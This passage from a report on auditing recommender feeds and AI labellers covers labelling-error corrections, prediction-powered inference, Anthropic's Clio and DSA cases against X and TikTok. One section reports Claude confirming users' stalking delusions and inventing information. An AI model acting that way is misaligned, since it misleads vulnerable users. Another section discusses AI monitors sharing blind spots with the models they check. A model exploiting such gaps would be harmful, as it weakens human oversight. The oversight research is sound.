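As with filters, false positives matter most when violations are rare. Pinterest therefore has people check a random part of each day's sample, and it applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The company wants to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%, and a small change in the model's behaviour could be mistaken for one. After an alert, staff rerun the labelling and send the most influential flags to experts.

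### When the labeller errs more on one feed

If a labeller makes the same mistakes on two feeds, the measured difference between them shrinks. With the model above, feeds that are truly 10% and 12% hostile would appear 13.5% and 15.2% hostile. The difference falls from 2 percentage points to 1.7, and the amplification ratio from 20% to 13%. An auditor would underestimate the ranker's effect but get its direction right.

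The problem is worse if the labeller makes more mistakes on one feed than on the other. Suppose both feeds are 10% hostile, but the ranked one has more sarcastic jokes, which the labeller often mistakes for hostility. The labeller's sensitivity is 0.90 on both feeds.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| True share of hostile posts | 10% | 10% |
| Specificity of the model | 0.95 | 0.90 |
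| Share the model flags | 13.5% | 18% |
| Corrected with the average specificity | 7.3% | 12.7% |
| Corrected with each feed's own specificity | 10% | 10% |

The uncorrected labels show an amplification ratio of 33% when there is no amplification. Using one correction for both feeds raises the ratio to 75%. Only correcting each feed separately, using human labels from that feed, gives the right answer.

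*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. A comparison that applied the same correction for judge errors to both models put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The paper measures judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. One judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's.

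Checking only the items that a model has flagged won't reveal the items it missed. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to pick out remote jobs from LinkedIn postings. The jobs it picked passed a precision check, but it had missed remote jobs that paid better, so the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. The fix was to check samples of both the jobs labelled remote and those labelled not remote, without knowing the model's labels.

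Models also refuse to label some items. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a paper on guessing people's demographic group from their names, predicts that models will refuse more often for some groups than for others. An auditor who drops the refused items could then be comparing groups that are missing different kinds of people.

### The choice of model and prompt

Before labelling anything, an auditor has to choose a model and write instructions for it. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much these choices matter. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, using at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. One task, for example, was to judge whether a sentence in a party manifesto is left- or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human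 labels and once with each set of machine labels.

Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of case gives an overall risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

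On one task, some labels scored 93% on a common measure of accuracy but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. How much people agreed with each other on a task didn't help predict this risk, so an auditor can't assume that a task is safe for a model just because people find it easy.

These figures partly reflect how the researchers defined an error. If human labels gave a p-value of 4.9% and machine labels gave 5.1%, that counted as a wrong conclusion. Error rates came close to 70% near the 5% threshold, but they were still substantial far from it. The models are also old now. Larger models did better, though with diminishing returns. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for the Llama models from 37% to 32%.

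Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still true for 70% of them. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction.

A platform that wanted to deny a bias and a critic who wanted to prove one could therefore each find a reputable model whose results supported their case. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) says, of disagreement among leading models, that choosing a model also means choosing a set of errors. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

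### Adding a small human sample

An auditor can combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out as

estimate = λ × M + (H − λ × m).

*M* is the rate the machine labels give for the whole pool, *H* is the rate people find in a small random sample, and *m* is the rate the machine labels give for that sample. λ sets how much weight the machine labels get. Like the doubly robust estimator for logs, the method starts from a model's predictions and uses real observations to correct them.

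Suppose the model from the first example flags 8.0% of 100,000 posts. People label 1,000 of them at random and find 35 harmful ones (3.5%), while the model flags 82 of the same 1,000 (8.2%). With λ at 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 × 8.0% + (3.5% − 0.4 × 8.2%), or about 3.4%. The model flagged a slightly higher share of the sample than of the whole pool, which suggests that harmful posts were slightly overrepresented in the sample, so the method lowers the human estimate of 3.5% a little.

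The estimate is unbiased, however bad the machine labels are, as long as λ is fixed in advance, the human sample is random and the human labels are right. The machine labels can only make it more or less precise. In this example, the error bar is ±0.9 percentage points at the best λ, compared with ±1.1 for the human labels alone and ±1.4 with λ at 1. At the best λ, 1,000 human labels combined with the 100,000 machine labels are about as precise as 1,500 human labels alone.

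That gain is modest, even though the model is right about 95% of the time, because most of its flags are false. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement from a tuned version of the method when a model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) gets more information from the same model by keeping the probability it gives to each label instead of only the most likely label. An auditor can use formulas from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate beforehand how many human labels a study will need.

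Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections. When there was no real difference to find, mixing human and machine labels without correction gave false positives in at least 30% of cases. One correction reduced this to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than the uncorrected mixture. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because accurate error bars are wider and make small effects harder to detect. The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels.

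### Summarising conversations with Clio

Labelling works when the auditor already knows what to look for. To find patterns that nobody had thought of, the AI company Anthropic built Clio, a system that summarises how people use its chatbot, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Summarise. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
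2. Cluster. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. Drop small groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
4. Describe. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
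5. Check for privacy. A model reads the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.
6. Organise. Clio sorts thousands of groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test it, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort because they wander between topics. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final descriptions. But they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* found that private information can leak.

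Clio can reveal misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam designed to rank highly in search engines. This kind of misuse becomes apparent when related accounts make hundreds of similar requests for articles full of keywords, even though any one request looks harmless.

The size threshold protects privacy but hides rare patterns. With a minimum of 50 conversations per group and a sample of 100,000, a pattern must occur in at least 0.05% of conversations to form its own group. Rarer patterns disappear or end up in a larger group with a less specific description.

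### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio's methods to look for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, judge moral questions for them or make their personal decisions. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and no person read any of them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as most programming questions. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these risks in the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe.

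The most common severe problem was reality distortion, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations. In one group of conversations, Claude told users over dozens of messages that they were right to believe they were being stalked or spied on, with replies like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

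Users' ratings wouldn't have exposed the problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks got a thumbs-up more often than average.

To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales each. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. This is decent agreement for such a subjective task, but 50 conversations are far too few to confirm a rate of 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated as severe just 0.7% of the conversations it read, about 770 of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations would probably not include any such mistake.

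Mistakes that rare cannot explain such a large gap between topics. But if Opus often rated mild cases as moderate, the measured gap would be larger than the real one, because conversations about relationships contain more mild cases to misjudge.

### Does the reader share the system's blind spots?

About 62% of Claude conversations that week were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study mostly used one Anthropic model to judge another. If training had taught both models to treat flattery as kindness, Opus would overlook the replies the study was meant to find. Opus rated over a thousand conversations as severe, so it caught some cases, but that doesn't show how many it missed.

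The validation can't settle this. The researchers used earlier AI ratings to help choose the 50 conversations and to include many that looked severe, which left little room for cases that seemed harmless to a model. They also found that Haiku's screening removed about 12% of conversations rated moderate or severe. But another Claude model produced those ratings, so the 12% excludes any cases that both models missed.

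Several studies have found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same, and also that errors are more similar between models from the same company, which would be a reason to use another company's model as the reader. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of which answer is better, found that errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

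Even using a different type of AI system to check outputs may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that both disagreed with human raters in the same places. The study could not establish whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, or human raters who followed unwritten rules. In the last case, what looks like an error shared by the models would partly be a fault in the instructions.

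Shared errors weaken the common strategy of having several models vote. If three models each miss 10% of harmful posts independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. If they miss the same posts, all three will miss 10%, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a way to correct for errors by comparing three or more imperfect labellers, without any labels known to be correct, but comparing labellers cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make.

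The problem is most severe when the same model both filters and audits. Suppose 200 of a platform's 100,000 posts are hateful, and the platform removes every post that a model flags, including 180 of the hateful ones. An auditor who then runs the same model on the remaining posts will find no hate speech, although 20 hateful posts are still up. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, but separate models can still miss some of the same posts.

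People could find the missed posts by reading a random sample of the posts the model passed as harmless. With 20 hateful posts among nearly 100,000, they would have to read about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

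## Who is allowed to look, and what have regulators done?

A platform's staff can use the company's database to draw a random sample of the posts that a filter let through and read them. Outsiders have only what they can observe themselves or what the company agrees to share, although EU law now requires the largest platforms to share more.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What the auditor still can't tell |
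|---|---|---|
| Outside observation, with test accounts or adverts | What the platform shows an account that behaves in a known way, and how one change affects it | How many real users get the same treatment |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw and did | What else the platform could have shown them, and how it treats people who don't volunteer |
| Research interfaces | Which public posts exist on a topic, and roughly how many views they got | Who saw which post, and why |
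| Published code | Which signals and steps the ranker uses | What the ranker does with real users and posts |
| Internal logs and experiments | How a change in the ranking affects what any group of users sees and does | Harm that nobody recorded |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video app shows teenagers large numbers of weight-loss videos. The auditor can use test accounts to show that an account with a 16-year-old's birth date gets more such videos after watching ten of them. Donated data can show how many of the teenagers who volunteered have feeds like that. The auditor can use a research interface to count the app's public weight-loss videos and their views, but not how many of the views came from the same few teenagers. The code might show that viewing time raises a video's score. But only the company can remove viewing time from the score for a random group of teenagers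 and see how their feeds change.

A company can also cut off access that its users have agreed to. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political adverts that volunteers saw. Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy.

### What X's code leaves out

Published code is most useful for finding explicit rules. The code that Twitter released in 2023 contained labels for whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and they soon removed them. Readers of the code learned that the company was collecting these statistics, but not the results.

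X's current ranker has far fewer rules to find, because it relies on a trained model based on the design of Grok, X's chatbot. To work out what a particular user sees, an outsider would need the model's learned parameters, the weight given to each action, the user's history and the posts available at that moment. Outsiders also can't confirm that the live service runs the published version.

The code can still help an auditor decide what to test, for example by showing that the ranker lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

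### What research interfaces return

TikTok and Meta offer interfaces that let approved researchers search public posts with a program. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of a real feed these interfaces cover. They ran one test account on Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, before and just after the US election, and one on TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. Both accounts engaged mostly with political content. The researchers saved more than 4,000 posts as the platforms showed them, then looked for the same posts through the interfaces.

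| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that researchers could retrieve | about 75% | about 50% |
| Data fields available for a retrievable post | 17% | 42% |

The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. For much of the study, researchers had full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the cutoff to 1,000 followers in November 2024, which would have covered 88.6% of the posts, and to 100 a year later, which would have covered 97.5%. Both percentages are upper limits, because the interface also leaves out deleted and age-restricted posts.

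On TikTok, most of the missing posts had probably disappeared from the platform itself. By 4 March 2025, only 76.7% of the posts that the test account had seen were still online, close to the share that researchers could retrieve. Depending on the date of the check, between 32.5% and 42% of the vanished posts had more than 100,000 plays.

These losses can bias an audit. Only 53.6% of the political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79.2% of the others. If 10 out of 100 posts in a feed were political, about 5 of those and 71 of the other 90 would survive, so a researcher who arrived a few weeks later would measure the political share as 7% instead of 10%. But the survival rate for political posts is uncertain, because the figures imply that only about a tenth of the TikTok posts were political.

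The figures for data fields have a weaker basis. The Instagram figure comes from a single post, for which the browser received 236 fields and the interface offered 100. The TikTok figure comes from an earlier comparison in July 2023. Many of the fields have no value for research, but some of the missing ones have names that suggest fact-checking labels, limits on sharing or demotion. Researchers who could see them might be able to tell a demoted post from an unpopular one. The platforms don't explain these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer are guessing what they mean from their names.

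Quotas limit what researchers can do with the posts they find. Meta allows 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments a week. Each test account saw 200 to 300 posts in its daily hour of browsing, so a researcher who needed one query per post would use up the week's quota on three to five days of one account's feed. The most discussed post had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to collect. Meta also forbids researchers to combine its data with other datasets without written approval, which makes it harder to connect what people saw with their survey answers.

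The study covered two accounts with political interests during election campaigns, when platforms may remove more posts than usual. Both companies have changed their rules several times since. Even with better coverage, these interfaces wouldn't record what the platforms showed users. The researchers needed test accounts to learn that.

### Test accounts under US law

Most platforms forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. American researchers long feared that breaking those terms was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Christian Sandvig, who helped to define the sock-puppet audit in 2014, was the lead plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case that challenged the law. Researchers in the case wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In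 March 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms doesn't violate the act. It dismissed the case because the planned research was legal under the act.

That ruling doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but did not decide whether a written policy alone can make access unauthorized.

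Platforms can also sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court held in 2022 that hiQ had probably not violated the act by collecting public profiles. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, partly through fake accounts its contractors created. A researcher who runs sock puppets in the US is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted, but could still be sued or lose the accounts.

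### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles matter most for background outputs.

- Article 34 requires the company to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These include risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health. The company has to consider how its recommender system contributes to them.
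- Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.
- Article 37 requires it to pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
- Article 40 gives regulators access to data and explanations of algorithms. It also lets approved researchers request internal data for studies of systemic risks, and under paragraph 12, researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public.

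The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks in how ChatGPT chooses its sources, but perhaps not in how it chooses which model answers an ordinary question.

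None of these articles sets a numerical standard for rankings. Meta's settlement over housing adverts limited how far an advert's audience could differ from the eligible audience, so a reviewer could recalculate the difference and compare it with the limit. A DSA auditor has to decide whether a measure is "effective" without knowing how many videos about self-harm in a row are too many. Auditors can more easily check that a company has a procedure for assessing risks than that its feed is safe.

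### How the audits and data access have worked

Companies published their first DSA audit reports in late 2024. The law bars fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one company, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as Meta did with its reviewer for housing adverts. The Commission opened its main investigations, into X in December 2023 and TikTok in February 2024, before those reports came out, so the audits didn't prompt them.

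Researchers' access to public data has been slow and uneven. Bekavac and Mayer cite a Commission report in which researchers describe unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms also asked to see drafts before publication. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had both broken the rules on access to public data. It said their burdensome procedures and tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

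The procedure for requesting internal data opened only at the end of that month. Researchers apply to a national regulator rather than to the company, though the company can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its security or trade secrets. This route could give outsiders the exposure records that are missing from both the research interfaces and the public DSA Transparency Database, which records moderation decisions.

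### X's fine and the action plan

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) gives three grounds: deceptive blue checkmarks for supposedly verified accounts, insufficient transparency, and failure to give researchers access to public data. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* adds that the transparency failure concerned X's public archive of adverts. None of the grounds concerned what X's ranker had shown people.

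The Commission is examining the ranker separately. In January 2026 it extended its 2023 inquiry to cover X's duty to manage the risks of its recommender systems, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). X had recently announced its switch to a recommender based on Grok. The Commission also opened a new investigation into Grok's other functions on X, mainly over sexualised images of real people.

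In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems with adverts and data access. X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster, and stop using its contract terms to ban them from scraping public data (collecting it from the site with a program). EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weak audit measures. Before accepting it, the Commission clarified several points that X must consider. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. It is appealing against the fine.

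Permission to scrape could matter more than a better interface, because scraping lets researchers save posts before they disappear. It is less clear whether the permission protects researchers who use sock puppets (fake accounts), because even if a post is public, the personalised feed around it exists only for one account.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The Commission then turned to feed design, making preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In July it accused Meta of breaking the DSA with the "addictive designs" of Facebook and Instagram, as EUbusiness reported.

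On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed breaches the law because of its "rabbit hole effect". The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*) that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network.

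The investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. The alleged fault is in the sequence of videos, and a moderator who checked them one at a time would have had no reason to remove any.

The first of the Commission's two findings was that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommender might lead people into these sequences (Article 34). Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that TikTok's 2025 risk report gives a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers dangerous challenges and contact with other users, and that the report includes little information on how often TikTok recommends similar videos after a first viewing or whether they become more extreme.

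Second, the Commission found that TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough (Article 35). Its main safeguard, "dispersion", is meant to avoid showing similar videos in a row, but it can do that without showing fewer of them. If 60 of the next 200 videos are about weight loss, TikTok can separate them all and the user will still see 60. Isola also points out that TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on removed videos, although dispersion applies only to videos that TikTok doesn't remove.

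The Commission also criticised the "Not Interested" button, because the ranker weights viewing time above the user's request to see less of something. Officials said the button stops working after a while. It worked better in Kaplan and colleagues' test with cloned accounts, but those accounts rejected every video on the topic. Someone who presses the button once and then keeps watching similar videos is closer to the case the Commission describes.

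TikTok may already have better evidence about its safeguards. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. That group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. But experiments on safety features need outside scrutiny, since TikTok decided who would go without the protection.

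### The evidence and what happens next

Martin reports that officials said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos. Mental health professionals and specialists in system design helped them. One official said the tests didn't require the exact algorithm, which is plausible because test accounts can show what a feed does without revealing how it works. The officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, since a system may behave differently during an audit.

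The secrecy makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge. They can't tell, for example, how many accounts the 20,000 videos came from. However, the Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a systemic risk, not that the feed made a particular person ill.

TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

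The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes these demands from the press release. There is a good case against using viewing time, since people on Kuaishou watched unwanted videos for about as long as other videos. But relying on what users say they want wouldn't protect everyone, because a teenager with an eating disorder may ask for weight-loss videos.

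In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that rule. Because of the word "solely", a ranker that gave a large weight to viewing time and a small one to survey answers might comply.
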